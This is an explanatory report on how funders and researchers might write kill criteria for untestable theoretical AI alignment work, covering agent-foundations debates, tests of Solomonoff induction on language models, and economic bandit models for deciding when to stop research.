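# Setting kill criteria for theoretical AI alignment research that no experiment can test

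## What is a kill criterion, and why is one hard to write for theoretical alignment work?

AI alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users want, and keep doing so as they grow more capable. Most people in the field run experiments on existing models, and they find out fairly often that they were wrong. A smaller group uses argument, definition and proof to work out exactly what an agent is, what it means for a system to have a goal, or how a rational agent should choose. They hope the answers will apply to AI systems that nobody has built yet. These theorists may work for years without finding out whether they are wrong, so they and their funders need some other way to decide when to give up.

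A kill criterion is a condition, written down in advance and usually with a date, that ends a line of work if it is met. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who advises companies on decisions, argues for such criteria in her book *Quit* (2022). Wharton's *It's Not You—It's Your Goals* (2023), a short guide to the book's advice, gives the example of continuing to develop a product unless it misses certain benchmarks within two months. Duke's general formula, in First Round Review's *Grit or Quit?*, is to quit if you have, or have not, reached a certain state by a certain date.

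The date in a kill criterion matters as much as the state. An actor who keeps landing small parts always has fresh evidence that success is near, and no single bad month is a reason to quit acting. In The Art of Manliness' *When to Quit*, a podcast interview, Duke recommends that new PhDs in the humanities look up how long people usually take to find a tenure-track post, mark that date on a calendar, and do something else if they haven't found a post by then.

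Duke's case for writing the criterion early rests on the work of Barry Staw, who began studying failing commitments in the 1970s. Staw found that people who get bad news about a project tend to put more into it, and that telling themselves to look at the decision afresh does not help. Writing down the warning signs beforehand, together with the action they should trigger, did help, as did letting an outsider decide. Climbers on Everest set their warning sign in advance. They leave the last camp at about midnight and turn round at 1 p.m., wherever they are on the mountain. The danger is descending the southeast ridge in the dark. Climbers can't observe that at 1 p.m., so they use the time as a proxy. It is a good proxy because they know roughly how long the descent takes.

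### A project that had one

X, the Google division for speculative technology, wrote a criterion of this kind for Project Foghorn, which set out in 2013 to turn seawater into liquid fuel. Its leader, Kathy Hannun, explains in *Three things I learned from turning seawater into fuel* (2016) that a gallon of petrol then sold for about $8 in the most expensive markets, such as Scandinavia, and that marketing, distribution and profit would take $3 of that. The team therefore had to stop unless it could see a way to make the equivalent of a gallon for $5 within five years.

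The team did make fuel, but it spent half its effort on a cost model. A chemical engineer who had built such models for oil refineries helped, and knew how much maintenance, labour and taxes would add. After about two years the model showed that the team could not reach $5, and Hannun ended the project before the five years were up. Even with a numerical target, Hannun found it unexpectedly hard to call a flaw fatal, because a breakthrough might always be close, and concluded that such decisions almost always rest on probability.

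Foghorn's success depended on a price. The team could measure the cost of extracting carbon dioxide with its own prototype, ask people in industry what hydrogen cost, and compare the total with a figure it had known from the first day. Nobody has found a comparable figure for judging a theory of agency.

### What the theorists do

Agent foundations uses mathematics and philosophy to study what agents are and how they reason, learn and choose. An agent is, roughly, anything that steers the world towards some outcomes rather than others. Researchers in the field hope to provide definitions for safe AI that still hold when a powerful system optimizes against them.

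*Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, illustrates how a formalisation, a mathematical definition offered as the exact version of an informal idea, can be wrong. Engineers design some secure electronics so that the stray radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, but an adversary still reads the secrets from subtler statistics. If the engineers had instead made the mutual information zero, no analysis of the radio signal could have worked. For example, let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the stray signal be Y = X². The covariance is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] = E[X³] − 0 = 0, so the correlation is zero, yet anyone who picks up Y learns whether X was 0. Mutual information is the sum, over all pairs of values, of p(x,y) log [p(x,y) / p(x)p(y)]. It is zero only if X and Y are independent, and here it is about 0.92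 bits. Zero correlation and zero mutual information are both formalisations of "no leak", but only zero mutual information is correct. Wentworth wants definitions as sturdy as mutual information for optimisation, goals and, if possible, human values.

Decision theory is the study of which option an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where much of this work began, writes in *Comment on decision theory* that the aim is to understand good reasoning better, not to build AI systems that follow one approved decision theory. Puzzles about counterfactuals (what would have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise) and about coordination between agents reveal gaps in the present understanding, and researchers hope that filling them will help people foresee how an advanced AI system could reason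 badly.

Conceptual work is a wider category, covering research that produces definitions, distinctions and arguments that neither an experiment nor a proof can fully check. It is meant to supply the threat models, strategies and safety arguments people use to decide what to build and test. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says people evaluate such work by thinking and arguing until they reach a view, with no later answer to check it against. Carlsmith's examples include early proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Some of these ideas became testable once models improved. When ideas stay untestable, Carlsmith rates the human record of judging them as fairly weak, because disagreement in fields like philosophy and futurism is so wide and persistent. Agent foundations belongs partly in this category, because proving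 its theorems does not show that it defined the right things in the right way.

*My research agenda in agent foundations* (Altair, 2023) describes how one person does this work. Alex Altair had worked independently since the start of 2022 and was at a stage roughly equivalent to beginning a PhD. Altair's questions include what exactly optimisation is, how to measure how much of it happens inside a system, and whether a powerful optimiser could have an inherently limited domain, which would help engineers build systems with contained effects. Altair looks for a definition that makes sense of a stock of examples, including a ball rolling down a hill, a cap that keeps water in a bottle, a gas at equilibrium, biological evolution and human beings. The next step is to prove theorems, which should apply to the real world, if only through a long chain of approximations. Altair spends a few days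 at a time on a research problem, learning mathematics or talking to other researchers, and checks a log to make sure that no one activity has crowded out the others.

Altair ran no experiments, and thought that running them at that stage would be dishonest because it would only tick off a scientific virtue, with no expectation of learning anything. Altair was also reluctant to estimate how long the work would take, since any such statement "would feel like a lie", but the agenda gives a rough timeline by analogy with a PhD. There should be something that could make a paper by the end of year three, and Altair hopes for a substantial body of results, even if they are negative, by the end of year six. Counting from the start of 2022, those deadlines fall at the end of 2024 and the end of 2027.

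This is close to a kill criterion, but Altair does not say what happens if a date passes with nothing to show. The agenda's only stopping rule is to drop a task after deciding that it is no longer valuable. The states also describe output, so a researcher could have a paper in year three and many negative results in year six even if the agenda was never going to help anyone build a safe system.

### Five ways to fail

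Suppose a researcher works on one of Altair's questions, how to tell whether a trained machine-learning system contains an optimiser, and looks for a definition and a theorem to answer it. The attempt can fail in at least five ways.

1. A proof is wrong. Somebody slipped in the derivation, and the theorem does not follow.
2. The problem has no solution. The researcher wants a definition that includes evolution, excludes the rolling ball and lets a computer find the answer from the system's internals, and no definition does all of this.
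3. The solution does not bear on real systems. The theorem is true, but it assumes unlimited computing power, or the definition picks out some property other than the one that makes optimisers dangerous.
4. The work is too slow. The right theory arrives after developers have built and released the systems that needed it.
5. The team is not up to it. Other people, with more mathematics or better judgement about what to try, would succeed.

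A referee or a proof assistant (software that verifies every step of a formal derivation) can catch a wrong proof by checking whether its conclusion follows from its premises. But if a problem has no solution, researchers may work for years without producing a proof to check, and the same can happen when a problem is merely hard. Sometimes a mathematician settles the question with an impossibility result, a proof that no object can meet a given set of requirements. Software can check that proof too, but only after someone has thought to look for it and found it.

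Irrelevance is worse, because irrelevant work can pass every check. In Wentworth's example, the engineers could prove that the correlation is zero and every checker would accept the proof, but the device would still leak. Wei Dai, who has worked on decision theory for many years, describes a similar problem in *On the purposes of decision theory research*. Verifying that an AI system has no decision-theoretic flaws would require a formal definition of such a flaw, and that definition might itself be flawed. Researchers could search it for mistakes indefinitely and still not know whether they had found them all. Dai thinks real progress is easier to recognise in decision theory than in other philosophical problems, because a solution must solve many puzzles at once, but he concedes that the lack of clear recent progress could count against the field.

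A derivation cannot establish anything about speed or talent. Better proof tools may speed up a slow agenda, but they do little for an irrelevant one. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) expected that within six to twelve months AI would take over well-specified technical tasks, such as proving a lemma whose strategy is clear. Africa did not expect AI to replace people within eighteen months at judging whether a formalisation captures the right concern. In three of five agendas that Africa considered, researchers had not yet found the right precise questions to ask.

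In *Agent foundations* (2025), Altair acknowledges that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones, and finds it hard to see how experiments would be relevant. A critic who disputes the point about experiments replies in *Many of our most foundational concepts have stemmed from first principles/philosophical/mathematical thinking* that a researcher in this position can keep proving lemmas with complete rigour and never discover that the theory does not fit the question. The critic is right about this risk whether or not experiments are relevant.

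### Stopping a paper, a team, a grant or an agenda

X ended Foghorn without declaring sea fuel a dead end. The research was at too early a stage for X, but others could continue it. X published the team's research and analysis in *The Foghorn Collection* (2016) so that other inventors could use it, and Hannun hoped that others would look for the cheaper hydrogen and carbon capture that the idea still needed.

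The same separation applies to theory. A wrong proof is a reason to withdraw a paper, though repairing a lemma often saves the rest of it. A team should stop if its members have gone as far as they can, but the questions stay open for others. A funder may reasonably end a grant because the money would do more good elsewhere, even if the work is going well. An agenda is larger than any of these. It is a connected set of research problems that people pursue for a stated purpose, and it ends only when everyone drops them. The good reasons to drop them are that they have no solution, that solving them would not matter, or that no team could solve them in time.

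No one person has the authority to end an agenda. New posts were still appearing on LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page in September 2026, well after MIRI had turned most of its effort elsewhere. Duke advises companies to write separate criteria for each level, from a single sales lead up to the whole business, and to make some criteria automatic while others only trigger a closer look. A funder who writes one rule for a grant and then treats the result as a verdict on the agenda has not separated these levels.

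### Too strict or too lenient

In this report, an agenda is sound if it would reach its stated purpose given enough time and effort. A kill criterion can end a sound agenda or let an unsound one continue, and Altair's dates show both errors.

A funder in 2023 could have turned the three-year estimate into a stricter rule, under which funding would stop unless the work produced a theorem that applied to an actual trained network by the end of 2024. Altair expected even incremental results to take years, so this rule would probably have ended the work whether or not it was sound. Stopping a sound agenda because it met a kill criterion is a false kill. A false kill does little harm if the theory would have come too late to use, but nobody knows that at the time. A looser rule could have asked only for a substantial body of results, positive or negative, by the end of 2027. Almost any diligent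 researcher would pass, so the rule would rarely end an agenda, even one that cannot succeed. Letting such an agenda continue is a missed kill.

The obvious fix is to choose an intermediate state, one that the agenda should reach early if it is sound and won't reach if it is not. It might be a theorem, the approval of experts, or the solution to a subproblem, a smaller question that the agenda must answer along the way. Duke likewise advises founders that a company with a six-month sales cycle should not wait six months to judge a new salesperson, because interest from potential customers should pick up within one month. Founders can rely on that sign because interest has come before sales in a great many companies. Alignment researchers have no comparable set of finished theories of agency that would show them which early signs came before success.

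A strict criterion may also change the work it measures. In the comments on Altair's agenda, one reader asked what the feedback loops were and whether they could be shorter than a few years. Another worried that pressure for speed and legibility would push people to work only on problems where progress is easy to see. That reader cited Einstein, who sensed at sixteen that something was odd about light and took about ten years to turn the thought into a theory. The first reader agreed that too much emphasis on fast feedback can damage research, but thought it premature to worry about that here, since the discussion was about having any fast feedback at all.

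## Is it true that no experiment can fail these agendas?

Altair's case against experiments, in *Agent foundations*, rests on four premises. One is that agency does not depend on material. A sum comes out the same on an abacus and on a chip, and Altair expects whatever makes something an agent to be the same in neurons and in silicon, so a researcher can study it without handling a physical example. Another is that powerful agents do not exist yet. Altair also expects them to be fatally dangerous by default, so building one to see what it does would be a bad trade. Present AI models are no substitute, according to Altair, because they do not show the phenomenon. (Altair has no quarrel with people who experiment on them to answer other questions, such as how to interpret a given model.)

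The remaining premise is that researchers have enough data but lack understanding. Chemists needed a great deal of data because everyday observation fits many different theories of matter. In AI, by contrast, Altair thinks people already know the underlying laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the algorithms that train the models. They want to work out what those laws will produce, such as what fraction of AI systems will come to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Altair believes that anyone who has lived among agents for decades has seen enough of them, and that the answers already follow from what people know, much as the truth of a conjecture already follows from the axioms.

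The premise about material would make experiments easier to find, not harder. If agency is the same in everything that has it, then any agent can serve as a test case, however simple.

The premises about powerful agents and present models support Altair's conclusion only as long as they stay true. Altair wrote in August 2025, and by November 2026 *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) was describing AI agents as increasingly capable and ubiquitous. Altair could reply that these are still not agents in the sense that matters, but nobody can check that reply yet because the research hasn't defined that sense.

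### The comparison with Turing

Altair's model for this kind of work is computability theory, the study of which problems a step-by-step mechanical procedure can solve. Once people had the right definition of computation, Altair argues, they could make progress on important questions without checking anything against the physical world. They did need some experience first. Archimedes could not have found the theory, because nothing in his life suggested computing machines, but Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have found it without transistors. People also invented programming languages that could express any computation before they built machines that could run them, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before they had quantum computers.

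According to Altair, Alan Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two readers, gjm and dsj, disputed this in the comments on *Agent foundations*. As dsj remembered Andrew Hodges' biography, Turing designed the theory to answer David Hilbert's question in pure mathematics of whether a mechanical procedure can decide which statements of formal logic are provable. Altair was not very confident in the original claim and was happy to have it flagged.

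The correction weakens the analogy. Hilbert had asked a yes-or-no question, so Turing could tell when the work was finished (the answer is no). Turing could also check his definition without an experiment. Alonzo Church had reached a very different-looking definition at about the same time, and Turing proved that the two pick out the same functions. Agent foundations so far has no question like Hilbert's, and no two independent definitions of agency that turned out to be equivalent.

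Mateusz Bagiński, another reader, found the analogy persuasive at first but then noticed that it assumes an answer to the main question, which is whether the theory of agents will resemble the theory of computation or the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some neat things but have to observe or simulate much of the behaviour. Bagiński gives the example of Kleiber's law, which says that an animal's metabolic rate grows roughly as its mass to the power 3/4. Biologists first found this relationship by measurement, and theorists later derived it from the geometry of the networks that carry resources round a body. Without the measurements, the theorists would hardly have known there was anything to derive. Bagiński thinks only experience will show what a future theory of agents looks like.

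### Humans and present models as test cases

The longest reply to Altair came from an anonymous commenter, a self-described outsider to AI safety, who rejected the claim that there is nothing to experiment on. The commenter noted that scientists routinely look for things nobody has yet found, such as room-temperature superconductors. Theorists of agency can already study both humans, who are generally intelligent and act as agents some of the time, and current AI models, which are somewhat intelligent, somewhat agentic and very cheap to query repeatedly.

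Researchers can check any consequences a theory of agency has for people or present models. If it has none, the commenter sees no reason to trust it about the first powerful AI systems, which matter most for safety. The commenter quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects the first artificial minds to be a mess of kludges with no cleanly separated goal. A theorist who says the theory doesn't apply to people because they are too messy would have to say the same about those systems, and could then never find out that the theory was irrelevant.

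The commenter also noted that Altair lacks data on how far real systems behave as agents at all. People pursue goals consistently in some parts of their lives and not in others. Distinguishing those parts might be the most useful thing a theory of agency could do, and it is hard to see how anyone could do it without observation.

Altair conceded a good deal in reply. Altair had used "experiments" narrowly, to mean things like running neural-network code at the present stage, not all contact with reality. Altair worried constantly about whether assumptions matched reality well enough, and wanted a theory that made testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but had no theory yet to check. After a little over three years of work, Altair would not have been surprised to need a few more.

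This claim differs from the one in the essay. If present models do not show the phenomenon, it is hard to see how a theory of it could make testable predictions about them. Perhaps Altair means that a general theory of agency would cover weak agents too, but then present models are test cases, and the only obstacle is that nobody has finished the theory. So the defensible position is that no experiment can fail the agenda *yet*. This is much easier to turn into a kill criterion, because a funder could set a date by which the theory must make at least one prediction about an existing system. Altair named no such date. Nate Showell, who compared the field to string theory, asked for such predictions, and Altair offered none.

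### What the history of science can settle

The commenter also claimed that attempts at difficult science without experiments almost always fail. A reader called aysja replied with a list of concepts that people reached largely by thinking, including Galileo's instantaneous velocity, Einstein's account of simultaneity, Claude Shannon's information theory, Turing machines, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal.

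The commenter objected to lists like this because people hear about the mathematics that later became useful and never about the far larger amount that did not, so the famous cases don't show how often such work succeeds. aysja agreed that there is a selection effect but thought it applied equally to laboratory work, since most experiments are forgotten too. aysja also thought that counting failures was the wrong measure, because a few concepts from this kind of thinking account for a very large share of all scientific progress. The expected value could therefore be high even if the success rate is low.

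The commenter thinks the forgotten experiments show the system working, because when an experimental idea fails, the result gives people a reason to stop pursuing it. According to the commenter, the theories on aysja's list survived because scientists later compared them with observations, repaired some and discarded others.

I think, or rather the record suggests, that both are right about different questions.

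 aysja's list is good evidence that correct concepts can come from thinking, and a funder who refused all such work would have refused some of the best science there is. It does not help anyone decide when to stop, because it contains no failures and no dates. For that purpose the commenter's point about how failures come to light matters more. A physicist whose prediction fails has a reason to drop the idea that week, while a theorist with no predictions has to notice that the idea has stopped being promising.

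Analogies with other sciences don't settle the matter either. The commenter quoted an older exchange about two groups who want to know how the planets move. One group insists on simple mathematics and wrongly picks circles, but its successors find the answer. The other group says that reality is too complicated for a simple rule and gets nowhere. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had answered that planets are unusually easy to formalise. Among sociologists studying happiness, or investors studying start-ups, the group that insists on simple mathematics might spend years on elegant equations while everyone else learned by trial and error. Ngo has since returned to the discussion to say that he has changed his mind dramatically and now thinks people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. A funder who relied on Ngo's choice of analogy would have received opposite advice before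 and after he changed his mind.

### Is "more empirical grounding" a coherent demand?

Many onlookers take the middle position that agent foundations is worthwhile but needs more contact with evidence. In June 2026, Fernand0 argued in *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, a short series of posts, that this position makes no sense. If agency is a well-defined subject like computability, the argument goes, a successful theory of it will be a self-contained network of concepts and proofs. It will not need empirical grounding, just as computability theory is not improved by building computers. If agency is ill defined, it might be meaningless, a confused mixture of several subjects, or something that makes sense only inside a larger framework. The empirical work should then go to whatever remains once people have cleared up the confusion.

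Future textbooks will either contain a self-contained theory of agency or not, but such a theory could still need evidence. Euclidean geometry is self-contained, and its theorems are as valid now as they were two thousand years ago, because they follow from its axioms. But astronomers had to find out whether the theorems describe the space around a star, and they do so only approximately. No further proof from the same axioms can settle a theory's applicability, meaning whether the axioms hold closely enough in the place where somebody wants to use them.

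The same is true of computation. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) explains how to check that an abstract description fits a physical device. The experimenter works out the end state the description predicts, runs the device, and compares the predicted and actual end states. The description is good enough if they differ by at most a small amount ε over a wide enough range of starting states. Computability theory does not include this check, but someone has to do it before relying on the theory's results about the device.

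In *Beyond Empirical Success*, Chuang and Guest (2026) distinguish three ways a computational model in psychology can fail. The model can be unfaithful to the theory behind it, its code can compute something other than what the modeller intended, or it can fail to match the phenomenon. Any of these failures can occur without the others, and later stages cannot correct an earlier one. A model can therefore fit the data and still provide little evidence about the theory.

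Fernand0 accepts that finding out which results are worth pursuing would be valuable, but places that work outside agent foundations proper. That is a reasonable way to draw the boundary of an academic field, but it does not help decide when to stop an agenda, because funders pay for an agenda to serve a purpose. Altair states that purpose as reducing the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and a valid theory that applies to no real system would not serve it. Nobody has the future textbook yet, either, and evidence about people and machines is one of the few ways to guess which kind of textbook it will be.

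Fernand0's companion post, *Bunk in AF*, is more useful to a funder. It describes a hypothetical disagreement between Alice, who thinks a non-empirical science of agency is possible, and Bob, who thinks there is no such field. Both agree that some current work is bunk, and that some of the bunk would be more valuable with empirical grounding. But Bob takes the bunk as evidence against the whole field and wants to rescue the good parts by making them empirical. Alice expects a young field to produce failed attempts, and would be content for the bunk to leave the field and become something else. A review panel with members who hold each view could therefore agree that much of the work is poor but disagree on whether to end it.

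### Two tests of Solomonoff induction

Some theorists have drawn predictions from their ideas. In the comments on *Agent foundations*, Cole Wyeth offered one about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for predicting how a sequence will continue. The method gives every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far a weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits. After 010101010101, a short program that prints 01 for ever outweighs the longer ones that print the same twelve digits and then something else, so most of the weight falls on 0 as the next digit.

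Solomonoff induction predicts with the universal distribution, a weighted mixture of all programs. If a 20-bit program generates a sequence, the method's total extra loss over a predictor that knew the program from the start is at most about 20 bits, however long the sequence. No computer can carry out the method exactly, because some programs never halt and no procedure can always tell which. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg argues that the method fails to meet the computability requirements that motivate it, and critically examines the claim that it is a theoretical ideal for machine learning.

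Wyeth predicted that language models would do reasonably well at this kind of prediction through in-context learning, meaning that they would improve as they read more of a sequence, with no change to their weights. Wyeth tested this on GPT-2, a family of small language models from 2019 trained on ordinary text. The models had to predict each next digit in 10,000 binary sequences drawn from an approximation to the universal distribution. The sampler came from *Learning Universal Predictors*, in which Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs. Wyeth compared the GPT-2 models with a network trained specifically on such sequences and with Markov models, which predict the next symbol from the last few.

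The specially trained network narrowly did best, and every GPT-2 model easily beat the Markov models. Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones, which counts somewhat against the idea that in-context learning approaches the ideal as models improve. The project took a week, and the specially trained network had only 52,000 training steps, compared with 500,000 in the original work. Wyeth left open whether the models approximate Solomonoff induction or do something else that also works. Even a crude procedure that guessed programs at random until one fitted would favour short programs, since random guessing finds those more often. Success on this test is therefore weak evidence for anything as specific as Solomonoff induction.

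Wyeth also pointed to *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025), which tests the reverse direction. Bloem trained a model on the output of random computation, with no natural language in the data, and then gave it real text. To make the training data, Bloem passed random characters through small neural networks with random weights, and fed some of the output through further random networks to add structure. The model trained on about 20 million of these sequences, each 512 characters long, before it was given real text.

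Bloem then tested the model without further training on Wikipedia, a German book, computer code, and several artificial sources. Random guessing needs 8 bits per character, and the model needed fewer on every source. On the real data it also did substantially better than a Markov model tuned to each dataset, and larger models improved further. On most of the artificial sources it did not beat the Markov model. When Bloem trained it further on Wikipedia or the Linux source code, it reached about the same final performance as a model trained from scratch, but with roughly a million fewer examples. That comparison leaves out the 20 million artificial examples the model had already been trained on, so the method reduces total training only if people reuse the model for many tasks.

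Wyeth described the two results together as "some empirical evidence" and called the connection very loose, which seems fair. The results show that an idea from theory can lead to experiments whose outcome nobody knows in advance, but not that the ideal method's guarantees carry over to a trained network.

In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) assumes that a trained predictor's average loss exceeds that of an ideal mixture by at most η bits per episode, and asks how large its error can be in one particular environment. The worst-case error grows in proportion to κ · η · 2^K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment and κ measures how far the agent strays from the behaviour that produced its training data. If κ = 1, K = 20 and η = 0.001, then κ · η · 2^K is about 1,050, while the largest possible error over 100 steps, on Suwandi's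 measure, is 200. So even a predictor that is within a thousandth of a bit of the ideal on average has no useful guarantee in that environment. Suwandi proves that this growth is unavoidable, and notes that earlier work comparing neural networks with Solomonoff induction does not establish the assumption about η for any deployed predictor. The theorems are valid, but it is unknown whether they apply to any existing system.

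### What would a failed prediction have ended?

If GPT-2 had lost to the Markov models, the result would have weakened the claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. Wyeth had set out to falsify that claim, and thought it would look baseless if language models could not predict such sequences reasonably well. The loss would not have affected Solomonoff's theorems or any agenda that uses Solomonoff induction as a model of ideal reasoning, since such an agenda need not assume that GPT-2 reasons ideally. The agenda's supporters could also have plausibly said that GPT-2 was too small, that it had seen little binary data, or that the sampler only approximates the universal distribution.

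Bloem's study contains such a failure. One artificial source produces six random bits followed by the same six in reverse. A truly universal predictor would master it easily, but Bloem's model did not. Bloem concluded that "universal" slightly overstates what the practical method achieves, and left finding a better approximation as a challenge for others. That is a sensible reading, and under it the failure did not end any line of research.

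Tests of a network's internal workings face a similar difficulty. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) develops a method for finding a simple causal model that summarises those workings, and tries it on a small network that had learned a divisibility task. One recovered factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with a concept the network might be using. Agreement with two other concepts was weaker, at 0.55 and 0.32 on a related measure, while concepts included as negative controls scored at most 0.14. But the paper warns that a low score could mean the network solves the problem in some other way, for example by a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million. A poor match might therefore be no evidence against the theory.

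John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions shows how this affects a whole agenda. He hypothesizes that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same high-level concepts that people use. His early project description, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, calls this an empirical claim that will need testing. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) has since proved conditions under which one agent can translate its concepts into another's. Yet Wentworth has remarked that anyone who tries to apply this work directly to language models is probably deeply confused about abstraction, language and agency. The plan is to work out the core of the theory before putting it into practice.

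Wentworth may well be right that the obvious applications are naive. But language models are the easiest nonhuman minds to test, and a hypothesis about a wide variety of minds ought to cover them, or its proponents should explain why it doesn't. If every direct application is dismissed as confused, negative results will be dismissed too. The anonymous commenter recalled that Wentworth had once said that if theory ran ahead of schedule while practice fell behind, theory might be losing touch with reality. Wentworth judged the gap too small to worry about yet. According to the commenter, a later attempt to build a practical product failed, and the theoretical work went on. Wentworth had not written down how large the gap would have to be to cause concern, or what should happen then.

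Experiments are not the only way to challenge such work. *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, October 2026), for instance, argues that FDT, a prominent decision theory, is ill defined. Theorists who do want an experiment to count can say beforehand which existing systems their theory covers. A theorem by Richens and colleagues, which Nayebi describes, comes close to doing so. An older result held that any successful controller must contain a model of its environment, but the "model" could be trivial, because on an easy task an agent can succeed by always taking the same action. The theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents that observe their environment fully, do not randomise their choices, and perform well on every goal in a rich family of multi-step tasks. It proves that any such agent must contain a good estimate of P(s′|s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads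 to state s′.

No experiment can refute the proof, but experiments can test whether a particular AI agent meets the theorem's conditions by seeing everything relevant, acting deterministically, and performing well across the whole family of goals. If every agent built so far fails any of these conditions, the theorem does not yet apply to any of them. A funder could give the theorists a fixed time to weaken the conditions enough for the theorem to apply to a real agent.

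## How much do years without a breakthrough tell us?

As long as a theory makes no predictions, the evidence that builds up most steadily is years without a breakthrough. Supporters can say that hard problems take time, and critics can say that the work has had enough time. A model from economics makes this disagreement more precise. Its inputs are a starting belief about whether the work can succeed, a success rate, the cost of the work and the value of success. Two people who accept the model but disagree about when to stop must disagree about at least one of these inputs.

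### The breakthrough model

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) studies players who divide their effort between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky option that may be good or bad. Its examples are health authorities trying a new drug and oil companies exploring a new site. A good option pays off at random times and a bad one never does, so the players gradually lose hope as they go without a success, and the first success makes them certain that the option is good.

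Now suppose there is one researcher, and a funder who starts with probability p0 that the agenda is sound. A sound agenda produces a breakthrough at rate λ a year. That means the chance of one in any short period dt is λ dt, however long the work has already gone on, and the chance that a sound agenda is still silent after t years is e^(−λt). An unsound agenda is certain to be silent. Bayes' rule divides the probability that the agenda is sound and silent by the total probability of silence, so the belief after t silent years is

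p(t) = p0·e^(−λt) / (1 − p0 + p0·e^(−λt)).

The formula is simpler in odds, which are p/(1 − p). Each year without a breakthrough multiplies the odds by e^(−λ), or about 0.90 if λ = 0.1. A funder who starts with a probability of 0.3 has odds of 0.43, and ten such years lower the probability to 0.14.

Anyone who says how long a sound agenda should take to produce a breakthrough has given a value for λ. A rate of 0.1 per year means an average wait of ten years and even odds of a breakthrough within about seven.

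"Years" here means years of full-time work. Keller and colleagues prove that the effort needed to lower belief from one level to another does not depend on how fast people supply it. Five researchers working for two years, with independent chances of success, therefore provide as much evidence as one working for ten. If one person has spent a day a week on a problem for a decade without a breakthrough, that counts as only two years.

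### When to stop

In the original model, a good option keeps producing payoffs after its first success, but a funder of alignment theory may want one particular thing, such as a usable theory of agency. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) adapts the model to that case. One of its examples is the $1 million prize that Netflix announced in 2006 for improving the accuracy of its film recommendations by 10%, a target that might not have been attainable. In this version, one success is worth V and ends the project, and work costs c a year.

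Consider one more short period of work, dt. It costs c·dt and succeeds with probability pλ·dt, so the expected gain is pλV·dt. The funder should continue while pλV is at least c, and stop when belief reaches

p* = c/(λV).

Normally the funder would also have to count the value of what it might learn from the extra period. Here that value is zero, because a failure only lowers the funder's confidence in the research and so can't make later work more attractive, while a success leaves no further work to decide about.

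Suppose an agenda has a 30% chance of being sound (p0 = 0.3), a sound agenda produces breakthroughs at a rate of 0.1 per year (λ = 0.1), a year of work costs 1 unit (c = 1), and a breakthrough is worth 50 (V = 50). The stopping point is when the probability that the agenda is sound falls to 1/(0.1 × 50) = 0.2, or odds of 0.25. The odds start at 0.43, so they have to fall by a factor of 1.71, which takes ln(1.71)/0.1, or about 5.4 years without a breakthrough. The chance that a sound agenda produces no breakthrough in that time is 1/1.71, or 58%.

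So the best rule has a false-kill rate of 58%. Its missed-kill rate is zero because an unsound agenda never has a breakthrough, but each one takes 5.4 years of work before the rule ends it. Keller and colleagues note that in their version, too, players who follow the best policy sometimes abandon a good option.

A funder could lower the false-kill rate to 14% by waiting twenty years, but would then spend more on average than the expected value of success. Stopping at 5.4 years gives a 12.5% chance of success, worth 6.25, for an average outlay of 5.0. Stopping at twenty years gives a 26% chance, worth 13.0, for an average outlay of 16.6. The extra years allow more sound agendas to succeed, but the funder also has to pay for all the unsound ones, which are the majority.

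The result depends heavily on V. If V is 500, the funder stops when its belief falls to 0.02, after about thirty years, and ends only 5% of sound agendas. Someone who thinks the theory might prevent an existential catastrophe could set V so high that the rule would hardly ever stop anything. But c includes whatever the researchers would otherwise have achieved. If their next-best project would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, higher stakes raise both c and V, and the stopping point may not move. High stakes are therefore a weak argument for continuing any particular agenda.

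It also matters whether success ends the project. In the version by Keller and colleagues, successes can recur, and a single player stops when their belief that the risky option is good falls to μs/[(μ + 1)(g − s) + μs], where s is the yearly payoff of the safe option, g is the average yearly payoff of a good risky one, and μ is the yearly discount rate divided by λ. With s = 1, g = 5 (a success worth 50 every ten years on average) and a discount rate of 5%, the stopping belief is 0.08 and the funder waits about 16 years. Someone who expects one breakthrough in the theory of agency to lead to many more should be much more patient than someone who wants a single result.

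A more talented team does not always deserve more time. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) point out in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* that a more capable researcher is more likely to succeed in the coming year, but their past failures are also stronger evidence against the project. With the other numbers unchanged, the funder should stop after one year if the team's λ is 0.07, after 6.7 years if it is 0.2, and after 4.7 years if it is 0.5.

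### How often do people stop sound work?

*Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) fits a version of this model to 14,444 proposals for internet standards. Anyone can submit a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the standards. The proposers revise it until they give up or the members reach a rough consensus to publish it. The paper treats consensus as the breakthrough and each revision as one period of work.

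An estimated 59% of the proposals could have reached consensus, and each revision of such a proposal had an estimated 17% chance of getting there. Only 31% of these proposals were published. Their proposers abandoned the other 69%, a higher false-kill rate than in the example above.

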